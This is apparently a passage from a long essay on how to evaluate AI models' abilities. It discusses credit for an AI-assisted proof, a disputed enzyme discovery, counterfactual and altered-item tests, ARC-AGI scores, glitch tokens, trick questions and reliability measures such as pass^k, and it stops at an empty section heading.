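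But the ability in question belongs to Alpöge and Claude together. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). That description fits quite different accounts of who did what. Alpöge may have had the decisive idea while Claude carried out an enormous amount of difficult work, or he may only have steered Claude away from a few dead ends. The finished proof can't settle this, because the validity of a step doesn't depend on who thought of it.

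Claude very probably supplied something essential to the proof. Many of the best mathematicians had worked on the problem over 167 years without solving it, so it is very unlikely that Alpöge would have solved it that autumn with pencil and paper. To find out how much Claude contributed, one could give the same model the problem with no guidance, or with guidance from a less expert person, although a fair repetition would need a model that hadn't read the proof. A full record of the conversations would be the next best evidence.

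A single proof also gives no success rate. Nobody outside the companies knows how many open problems their models have tried and failed to solve, and a system with a proof checker can discard any number of bad attempts until one passes. This works well in mathematics, but the bookkeeper has no such checker and needs to know how often the first answer is wrong. To measure a success rate, an examiner should fix a list of open problems in advance, limit time and computing power, and count the failures as well as the successes.

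### The enzyme that Copenhagen already knew

Outside mathematics it can be much harder to establish that nobody knew the answer. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced a finding from the company's new biology laboratory. Claude had noticed an odd feature in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, a long row of evenly spaced repeats next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA). Biologists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as a similar row of repeats.

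*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists gave Claude one instruction, to look for unknown systems built around a reverse transcriptase among 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents powered by Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours in 949 sessions without human input, and filed 19 reports. In one session, an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and wrote its report.

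Within days a researcher said this wasn't new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a story from the New York Times, reports that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude and found that Anthropic's result matched it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, first came across the enzymes in 2022, and that his team knew about the repeats more than a year before the announcement. The team hadn't published any of this, but they regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team typed.

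Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues also give some positive evidence in the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They cite session transcripts in which Claude recognises the repeats while reading the DNA, and they found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

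Judging by the transcripts, Claude quite likely saw the repeats in the data. The repeats are there, the agent counted them, and it had examined many other candidates along the way. A system that searches so widely can come across something odd without a tip. But we can't tell from the transcripts why the agent thought this enzyme deserved a closer look, because a text from its training could have influenced it without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

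Mestre has shown that exposure was possible, not that it happened, and he has not accused Anthropic of deliberate copying. CNN's October article *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's own accounts differ slightly on how much people guided the work. Bot Mutiny notes that the announcement limits the scientists' part to the first prompt and the laboratory work, while the technical report describes the authors directing the analysis after the 21.5-hour search. Even the first prompt contained a useful hint, since somebody had decided that reverse transcriptases were a good place to look.

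Other biologists object to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports their argument that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and finding out what it does is the real work. Anthropic doesn't yet know what this system does. The objection affects how impressive the result is, but not whether Claude remembered it. The Copenhagen group found the system first, but that doesn't settle whether Claude worked independently, because two groups often find the same thing without knowing about each other.

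Besides denying the charge, Anthropic could search its training data for the Copenhagen team's unpublished descriptions and for "jumbotrons", their nickname for the enzymes, and let an outsider check the results. It could also repeat the database search with a model whose training ended before the team's first conversations with Claude, although an older model might fail only because it is weaker. To test the next claim of this kind more cleanly, researchers could ask several laboratories to seal descriptions of unpublished findings that they have never typed into a chatbot, then count how many the agents can find in the same public databases.

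## Testing whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar questions

A new question can still be familiar if it resembles questions in a model's training data. No model has trained on a word problem written this morning about three friends sharing apples, but every large model has trained on thousands of similar problems, and a routine that worked on those will probably work on this one. The models trained on rewritten MuSR stories improved through this kind of shallow generalisation.

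To test whether a skill extends beyond familiar questions, an examiner has to deliberately ask unfamiliar ones. This requires some idea of what is familiar to a language model, which can differ from what is familiar to a person.

### Common tasks and probable answers

In the first phase of training, every adjustment to the weights makes text that people wrote more probable. A task that people often write about, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, leads to far more adjustments than an equally simple one that hardly anyone mentions, such as multiplying by a different fraction and adding a different number. The model also learns which sequences of words are likely in general, which usually helps but can pull an answer towards ordinary-sounding text when the right answer is unusual.

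McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, used this reasoning to predict where models would fail. They expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks with a single right answer, where probability should make no difference. Tests of five models on eleven tasks confirmed both predictions. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report a larger gap. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if there were 30 and 17% of the time if there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

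Shift ciphers are a convenient way to study whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar questions. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?", and the reader decodes it by moving every letter back one place. The procedure is the same for every shift and every message, but a shift of 13 appears in internet text over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. People on forums use it to hide spoilers because 13 is half the alphabet, so the same step both encodes and decodes.

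Bayes' rule shows how the probability of the answer can get into a task like this:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right is how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second is how probable the answer is as a piece of text. For someone who applies the cipher perfectly, the first term is zero for every wrong answer, so the second has no effect. Suppose instead that a model's decoding is a little uncertain, and the first term favours the right word over a wrong one by six to one. The right word is still the more probable answer if both words are equally common in that position, but if the wrong word is twenty times as common, it is favoured by 20 to 6. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

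The same team repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). o1 did much better than its predecessors but still decoded only 47% of the messages with the least probable answers, compared with 92% of those with the most probable ones. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

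Rare tasks were less of a problem for o1. It decoded shift ciphers about as well with a shift of 12 as with 13 when the hidden sentence was probable, and did worse with 12 only when the sentence was less probable. It had trouble sorting words into reverse alphabetical order only when all the words began with the same letter. When forming acronyms, it scored 100% with the words' first letters and 99.9% with their second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Two tasks can therefore differ in difficulty even when a model scores near 100% on both. An examiner may find the difference by counting tokens or by making both sets of items harder.

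Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, also tested GPT-4o on nonsense words encoded by shifting each letter along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, it decoded all 25 English texts but only 28% of the nonsense ones. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the English and 32% of the nonsense. When told to write out the full table of letter pairs before answering, GPT-4o wrote correct tables, but with a shift of 9 it usually failed to apply them, and only 2% of its answers were correct.

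Musawi and Lu attribute the gap between English and nonsense to memorised pairs of words and their coded forms, and argue that nonsense is no harder to decode because the procedure is the same. This is doubtful, because someone who decodes a word as "tablf" can tell that a letter is wrong, but can't spot errors in nonsense this way. Models also process tokens instead of letters, and nonsense usually breaks into more tokens, which gives a model more opportunities to make a mistake. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the nonsense items are harder. Names are a more realistic kind of improbable text, and *CipherBank* (2025) reports that models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, often got names wrong when decrypting messages.

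Both studies date from the spring of 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A model with permission to run programs can also decode any shift with a few lines of code. But the effect is easy to check for in ordinary work. The bookkeeper could include invoices from suppliers with oddly spelled names, or with totals just off a round number, and see whether the model tends to change them to more usual spellings or round numbers, which are also the hardest errors to spot by eye.

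### Changing one thing at a time

The general method is to take a question that the model answers correctly, change one thing about it, and see whether the model still answers correctly. The examiner has to decide what to change and work out beforehand how the change should affect the answer.

| What changes | Example with an invoice | Right answer | What an error may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name | A different supplier | Stays the same | The model relied on something it knew about the name |
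| The numbers | Different amounts | Changes | It remembered the old answer, or its arithmetic is weak |
| An irrelevant sentence | A note that the van arrived late | Stays the same | It tries to use every detail |
| A decisive fact | A stamp saying "paid" | Changes | It answers by the type of document, whatever the details |
| A rule of the task | The books close on the 25th instead of on the last day of the month | Changes for some invoices | Its routine works only under the usual rule |

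A good test includes changes that should alter the answer and changes that shouldn't. A model that always repeated its first answer would look perfectly stable if the examiner only swapped names. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026), a set of problems about applying rules to cases, includes both kinds of change. Each original problem has four variants: one only reorders the facts and rules, one adds irrelevant material, one edits a fact that the decision depends on, and one edits which rule takes priority. A program works out the right answer to each.

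The altered item should be as hard as the original. This is easy to arrange when changing names, and fairly easy when changing numbers, as long as the new numbers have about as many digits as the old ones. It is much harder to arrange when changing rules. For example, many musicians transpose a tune into another key by first recalling it in the usual key and then shifting every note, so transposing takes them two steps and recalling takes one.

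The examiner also has to check that the model picked up the change. A model that misses the new closing date will put invoices in the wrong month even if it could have applied the date correctly. The examiner can usually tell by asking a simple question under the same instructions, such as which month an invoice dated the 27th belongs to.

Finally, people should answer both versions, with the same instructions and enough time. If they also do worse on the altered items, those items are probably harder. Their answers also expose changes that make a question ambiguous. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, a 2026 study of questions about what story characters think and want, used minimal edits, such as turning "like" into "dislike", to reverse the right answer. The researchers inspected their best models' remaining errors by hand and found that most came from edits that had left the right answer unclear.

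### Addition in base 9

In the best-known study of changed rules, *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took eleven tasks that models did well on, such as arithmetic, programming, chess and drawing, and changed a condition in each that people normally take for granted. They called the altered versions counterfactual tasks.

Wu and colleagues' simplest example is addition in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10, and a column carries as soon as it reaches nine. The method is otherwise the same as in ordinary arithmetic, but 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. To check that the models understood the new base, the researchers separately asked them for the number that follows a given one.

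The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it worked step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version | Check that it understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
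| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

Without step-by-step working, GPT-4 added correctly 100% of the time in base 10 but 23.4% of the time in base 9. It did little better than guessing, which would score 50%, when judging chess openings from an altered starting position, even though it could say where the pieces stood.

Familiarity seems to explain much of this. GPT-4 did much better in base 8 and base 16, which programmers often use, than in base 9, even though base 9 is closer to base 10. Performance drops less in deduction, perhaps because logic puzzles with absurd premises are common in textbooks.

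Wu and colleagues concluded that models often rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. They did not claim that the models couldn't reason at all. Most scores on the altered tasks were above chance, and models that did better on a usual task generally did better on its altered version too. They also accepted that the usual and altered items might not be equally hard, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol.

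A further experiment weakens the pessimistic reading. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues stress that this was still below its 99.9% accuracy in base 10. But sixteen examples are hardly enough to teach addition from nothing, so GPT-4 more likely had most of the skill already, and the examples helped it apply that skill in an unusual setting. A user who simply asked, without giving examples, would still get the lower accuracy.

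They did not test people, but suggested that people might also do worse in base 9 under time pressure and could get it right with enough time to revise. This is plausible for someone who understands place value, though many adults would struggle to explain it. Without human results to compare, it is unclear how much of the 60-point drop is specific to language models.

Someone who wants a model to add up prices has no reason to care how well it adds in base 9. The base-9 test matters only if someone uses the base-10 score to claim that the model understands addition, because understanding is supposed to carry over to other bases.

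### The five small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (October 2024) applied the method to GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 different ways. They kept the numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic didn't become much harder, then tested 25 models.

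New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models' scores. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the original benchmark and 94.9% on the new versions, and o1-preview went from 94.9% to 92.7%. Some smaller models dropped more, with Google's Gemma2-9B falling from 87% on the 100 original problems to 79.1%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasised how much scores varied between sets of 100 versions. For Gemma2-9B, the gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points, but chance alone would produce a gap that large. If a model has a 79% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and Gemma2-9B's was 3. The spread does show that the model solved some versions of a problem and failed others, because a model that always solved the same 79 templates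 would have scored 79% on every set.

Other researchers also disputed the statistics behind the drop in scores between the original problems and the versions with new names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the 100 originals as exact, although a score from so small a sample is uncertain. They later acknowledged that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, which allow for this uncertainty. The evidence that new names and numbers lower scores is therefore weak for most individual models, though 21 of the 25 scored noticeably higher on the originals than on the typical new set.

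The results are much harder to dismiss when the problems include an irrelevant clause. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Clauses like this lowered GPT-4o's score to 63.1%, o1-preview's to 77.4% and Gemma2-9B's to 22.3%. Showing several models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause didn't restore their scores.

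Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning. School problems rarely include a number that the solver shouldn't use, so a habit of using every number would serve a model well in training. This explanation fits the kiwi problem, but some of the other altered problems are less clear. In one, the solver has to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think the question was about what remained, because otherwise there would be no reason to mention the donation. Other wrong answers are plain mistakes. When a problem gave today's prices and added that prices had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices.

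Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a grade-school pupil who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary like this, but they tested no pupils, and irrelevant numbers easily mislead children too. The 17-point drop for o1-preview shows that it was easier to mislead than one would expect from its score of 94.9%, which matters to anyone using it on documents that contain irrelevant details. We don't know whether it was easier to mislead than a person.

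### Altered questions since 2025

Results like these have quickly become dated, and how developers train a model seems to matter. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, a small edit that reversed the answer lowered scores by 14 to 17 points for models trained on examples of right answers, but by only 5 to 8 points for models trained with reinforcement learning. The latter drop was even smaller when ambiguous edits were excluded. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, so the drops from 2023 probably overstate the problem for these newer models.

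In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question, then a changed version of it, and then a version that undid the change. The last answer should match the first, whether or not the first was right, so the test needs no new answer key. On GSM8K, most of the models were right more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorised answers. On short programming questions, the models were generally more consistent than accurate.

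This is useful when nobody has worked out the answers to the altered items, but its results are easy to misread. Each model gave all three answers in one continuous reply, so it could score well by copying its first answer, or badly by misunderstanding the instruction to undo the change. The models were small open ones, none of them close to the leading models of the time.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests much stronger models on WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. These questions have no single right answer, so the benchmark scores the explanation. A program splits each reply into claims and checks whether the reply supports each link from cause to effect. It also marks the reply against a list of points for that question, such as whether the reply sticks to the premise. The final score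 is the average of the two marks.

GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. GLM-5.1 scored lowest, with 51.99. Among replies that scored below 60, Wang and colleagues found that every model's most common fault was a gap in the chain of causes. Replies also drifted from the premise, for instance by returning to real-world assumptions. This happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's low-scoring replies and in 30% to 39% of the other models'.

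Wang and colleagues didn't ask matching questions about the real world, so these scores don't measure how much an unfamiliar premise lowers performance. A model that explains causes just as loosely when the premise is true would get the same marks. Half of the score depends on how explicitly the reply states each link, so a good but concise historian might do badly, and a score of 64.62 doesn't mean that a third of the answers were wrong. GPT-5.4 marked every answer, which could favour a model from the same company, although its final scores agreed fairly well with those of human markers (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.94 between humans).

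The questions may not be very unfamiliar either. Wang and colleagues collected them from public sites such as Quora and the *xkcd* author's *What If?* pages, where people have already discussed many of them at length. WhatIfBench is decent evidence that models in 2026 still wrote fluent explanations with missing steps. To support a claim about transfer, it would need to pair each question with a real-world one and have people answer both.

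The older tests are also worth repeating on current models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses critical results from Apple, including a puzzle study debated in 2025, as products of a training quirk in obsolete models. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Because he works for their developer, his claim should be tested independently, which anyone with access to the models can do. The GSM-Symbolic templates have been public since 2024 and newer models may have been trained on them, so it would be better to write new ones.

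### What a ten-point drop means

Suppose an examiner gives a model 200 items in their original form and again with one thing changed. The results look like this:

| | Altered item right | Altered item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 140 | 30 |
| **Original wrong** | 10 | 20 |

The model got 170 originals right (85%) and 150 altered items (75%), a drop of 10 points. The 160 items with the same result both times don't contribute to the drop. It comes entirely from the other 40, of which 30 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. With *b* = 30, *c* = 10 and *n* = 200, the standard error is

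√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 2) / 200 ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, so the drop is somewhere between about 4 and 16 points. If the change had made no difference, a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about once in 450 tests.

If an examiner lost track of which altered item belonged to which original, they could compare only the two percentages, and the interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 18 points. Keeping the pairs together takes no extra work and gives a more precise estimate.

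The change probably lowered the model's accuracy, and a user whose documents vary in this way should expect accuracy closer to 75% than 85%. After one change, the model failed about 18% of the items it had previously solved (30 of 170). But it still solved most of them, which would be surprising if it had only been reciting answers and the change required a new one.

The model's 10-point drop could occur because the altered items are harder or because the model misread the new instructions. Suppose people who answer the same pairs fall from 90% to 82%. Then perhaps 8 of the model's 10 lost points reflect difficulty, leaving few that a special weakness might explain. If people score 90% on both versions, difficulty is a much less likely explanation.

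Some answers would also have changed even if the questions had been left unaltered, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs or after a harmless rewording. The examiner can find out how many by running the original questions twice. If about 10 items improve and about 10 get worse between the two runs, this instability probably explains the 10 that improved in the table and some of the 30 that got worse.

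A small drop is equally easy to overinterpret. If the model had scored 85% on both versions, it might have a general method, or it might also have been trained on questions like the altered ones. Changing only the names also would not show how the model performs when a rule changes. The examiner should choose changes that resemble the differences between the test and the intended use, and report the result for each kind of change separately.

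### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system learns tasks it hasn't seen before, rather than how well it handles altered versions of known ones. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by moving every blue shape to the nearest edge. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for the official score are hidden, so remembering answers shouldn't help.

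A harder version followed in 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

The third version replaced the grids with small interactive games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every game, and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same setup.

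GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100%, which ARC Prize verified, on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. This was about 30 points higher than its score on the standard setup, a difference more than three times the gap between Astra and Fable on that setup. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would therefore suggest that Astra was far ahead, although Fable led when both models used the standard setup.

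Either setup can mislead. A standard setup treats all models alike, but it may handicap a model for reasons unrelated to learning, such as by discarding notes the model needs for its next move. An adapted setup can remove that handicap, but it may also include advice about how such games usually work, in which case the people who wrote it have done some of the learning for the model. To interpret the 100%, one would want to know exactly what the adaptation supplied and how Fable 5.2 would do with equivalent help.

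The larger dispute is over what explains the gains. Models may have become better at learning new tasks in general, or developers may have trained them on so many ARC-style puzzles that a hidden puzzle is no longer really new. Hiding the official puzzles doesn't prevent this, because both the grids and the games are easy to imitate and a program can generate thousands of practice puzzles.

Some evidence supports the less flattering explanation. Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of visual analogy puzzles by using what they call surface-level shortcuts, according to Quanta Magazine. In the same article, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that models mostly don't learn the procedure behind a type of problem, and improve because developers give them ever more examples and better training signals.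 The March 2026 scores also fit this explanation, since what models had learned from grid puzzles helped them little with the games. However, the games require exploration and memory as well as finding a rule, and the standard setup may have held the models back.

A model can't solve the hidden games by recalling the ones it practised on, because the games are different. Even a model that scores 79% has to work out the goal of each game. People also get better at unfamiliar games by playing many others, and few people would dismiss that as merely training on one type of task. The skill is more impressive if it applies to a broader range of tasks. If practice on ARC-like games helps only with similar games, the gain is shallow, but if it also helps with an unfamiliar piece of software, the gain is much closer to what Chollet set out to measure.

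The scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but other tests could. Developers could disclose how much ARC-like material they trained on, and researchers could train two copies of a model, with and without that material, then compare them on unrelated new tasks. A simpler option for outsiders is to design a test in a secret format, wait until a model's weights are fixed, and record its score on the first attempt, along with the scores of people who are equally new to the format. After that first attempt the format is known, and later scores will again mix learning with practice.

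## Measuring rare and unexplained failures

A model that copes well with unfamiliar questions may still get an ordinary invoice wrong for no apparent reason. It fails on some inputs every time, although they look like thousands of others that it handles well. It fails on other inputs only in some runs, because it picks each token partly at random. An examiner needs to test many different inputs to find the consistent failures, and run each input many times to find the occasional ones.

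### Odd failures and their causes

In early 2023, the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins noticed that GPT-3 couldn't repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. It replied with an unrelated word, such as "distribute". Researchers now call such strings glitch tokens, and *GlitchMiner* (2024) reports that they can make a model produce repetitive, nonsensical or irrelevant text.

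The cause of glitch tokens is fairly well understood. Developers fix the list of tokens before they train the model. If a string is on the list but hardly appears in the training corpus, the model has little chance to learn what to do with it. Examiners can't rely on a single list of strings to avoid, because the affected tokens differ even between closely related models. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the Llama 2 models had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of about a third. Researchers were still working on the problem in October 2026, when *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposed repairing finished models by splitting the affected text into different tokens. It is less clear which of the leading models still have glitch tokens, but anyone who has a model's token list can test for them by asking the model to repeat each entry.

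In 2024, GPT-4o and other leading models often counted two r's in "strawberry", and miscounted letters became a popular joke. Tokens are again a large part of the explanation. A model receives the word as two or three pieces rather than as letters, so it must have learned how each piece is spelled. Reasoning models usually avoid the error by spelling the word out before they count. But the mistake persisted after the first reasoning models were released, and in August 2025 users got GPT-5 to keep answering that "blueberry" has three b's. A short program can produce ten thousand words and count their letters, so measuring how often a current model still makes this mistake takes an afternoon.

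KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, had played millions of games against itself in training. A team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program played so badly that human amateurs could defeat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it. In February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the same method to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

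KataGo's network evidently misjudges ring-shaped groups, though nobody has fully explained why. Its developers later added such positions to its training. In 2024 the team behind the attack trained new attackers that still won most of their games against the improved program. KataGo isn't a language model, but it shows that a program with a superhuman record against ordinary opponents can still have a weakness that a person can learn to exploit.

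### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car needs to be there. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that Opper, a company that sells access to many models, asked 53 models the question once each, and 42 recommended walking. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 15 sometimes, and 33 never. When 10,000 people answered the same question by choosing between two buttons, 71.5% chose to drive.

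Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated the cause in seven open models. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded how strongly each model favoured "walk" over "drive". They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that understood the problem would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, but the tested models' preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for the coffee shop. The need to bring the car did shift their preference towards driving, but by roughly the same amount at every distance. In six of the seven models, this shift was too small to outweigh a short distance, and the switch to "drive" came at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

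This explanation is enough to predict other failures, though it doesn't cover what happens inside the model. Models should also go wrong when the destination is close and something besides the person has to be there. Li and colleagues tested this on ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as available in July 2026. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

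The same study shows that a right answer to a trick question can mislead too. A model might answer "drive" because it accounts for the need to bring the car, or because it always picks the more cautious option. The researchers therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden condition, for example by having someone move a lamp instead of a couch. Claude Opus 4.6 was right nearly every time the condition applied, but 18% of its answers treated the condition as applying when it didn't. The human raters made this mistake about 10% of the time, but that figure understates their error rate because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed.

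Models often fail to use knowledge they have. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, among irrelevant numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. The researchers deliberately kept questions that a strong model had already got wrong, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Models could often supply the missing fact when the researchers asked about it without the misleading task.

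A newer model may fail a question that its predecessor answered correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the five models that answered Opper's question correctly ten times out of ten. In a later, undated poll by Opper, its successor Claude Opus 4.7 voted to walk, even though its explanation concluded that the owner must drive. One vote is weak evidence, and none of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Those models may well answer the original question correctly because it has circulated widely online since February, so an examiner should use a new question of the same type.

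### What an average hides

If each model attempts every item once, two very different models can both score 90%. One has a 90% chance of success on every item, while the other always succeeds on 90% of the items and always fails on the rest.

Repeating the items can distinguish two models that both average 90% on a test. If one model has a 90% chance of answering any item correctly on each attempt, it will get a given item right eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the other always answers the same 90% of items correctly and always fails the rest, it will get eight out of eight on 90% of the items. Its user can learn which items to keep away from it. The first model's user can't trust any single answer, but can gain a lot by asking several times and taking the majority answer.

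Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With nine successes in ten attempts, there are 45 ways to choose eight attempts and nine of them avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. That is well below 43% because a model with a 90% chance of success will sometimes get ten out of ten and score 100%. Over many tasks, the estimates average out to 43%.

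A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits tasks where a program can identify a successful attempt, as a proof checker does. Pass@k rises with more attempts while pass^k falls, so readers need to know which one a developer is reporting.

On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it always solved the same 61% of tasks. The result in between suggests that it solved some tasks nearly every time and others on only some attempts.

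Newer models show the same mixture. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026), a test of agents on data analysis in several stages, gave each agent every task three times. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved about 26 at least once but only 15 all three times. In another group, GPT-6 Astra got every task either right all three times or wrong all three times. In a third group, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task all three times. Users can learn much more from sorting tasks into always solved, sometimes solved and never solved, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does, than from the average.

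Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied whether these problems shrink as models improve. They tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of agent tasks and ran each task five times. Accuracy rose a lot, but the paper's overall measure of reliability rose only a little. Results varied between runs even when the researchers set the temperature to zero, which should remove chance from the choice of tokens. Rounding errors and the load on the model provider's servers can still change an answer.

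Part of this gloomy result depends on how they keep score. For whether a task succeeds consistently, they use

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always fails gets the full mark of 1, just like one that always succeeds. Smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better on consistency, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. A simpler possibility is that weak models fail hard tasks every time. The overall score also penalises an agent that takes different routes to the right result or whose costs vary, which an auditor may care about and a bookkeeper may not. Still, the finding that agents often fail tasks they can solve doesn't depend on these choices.

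### How many clean trials are enough?

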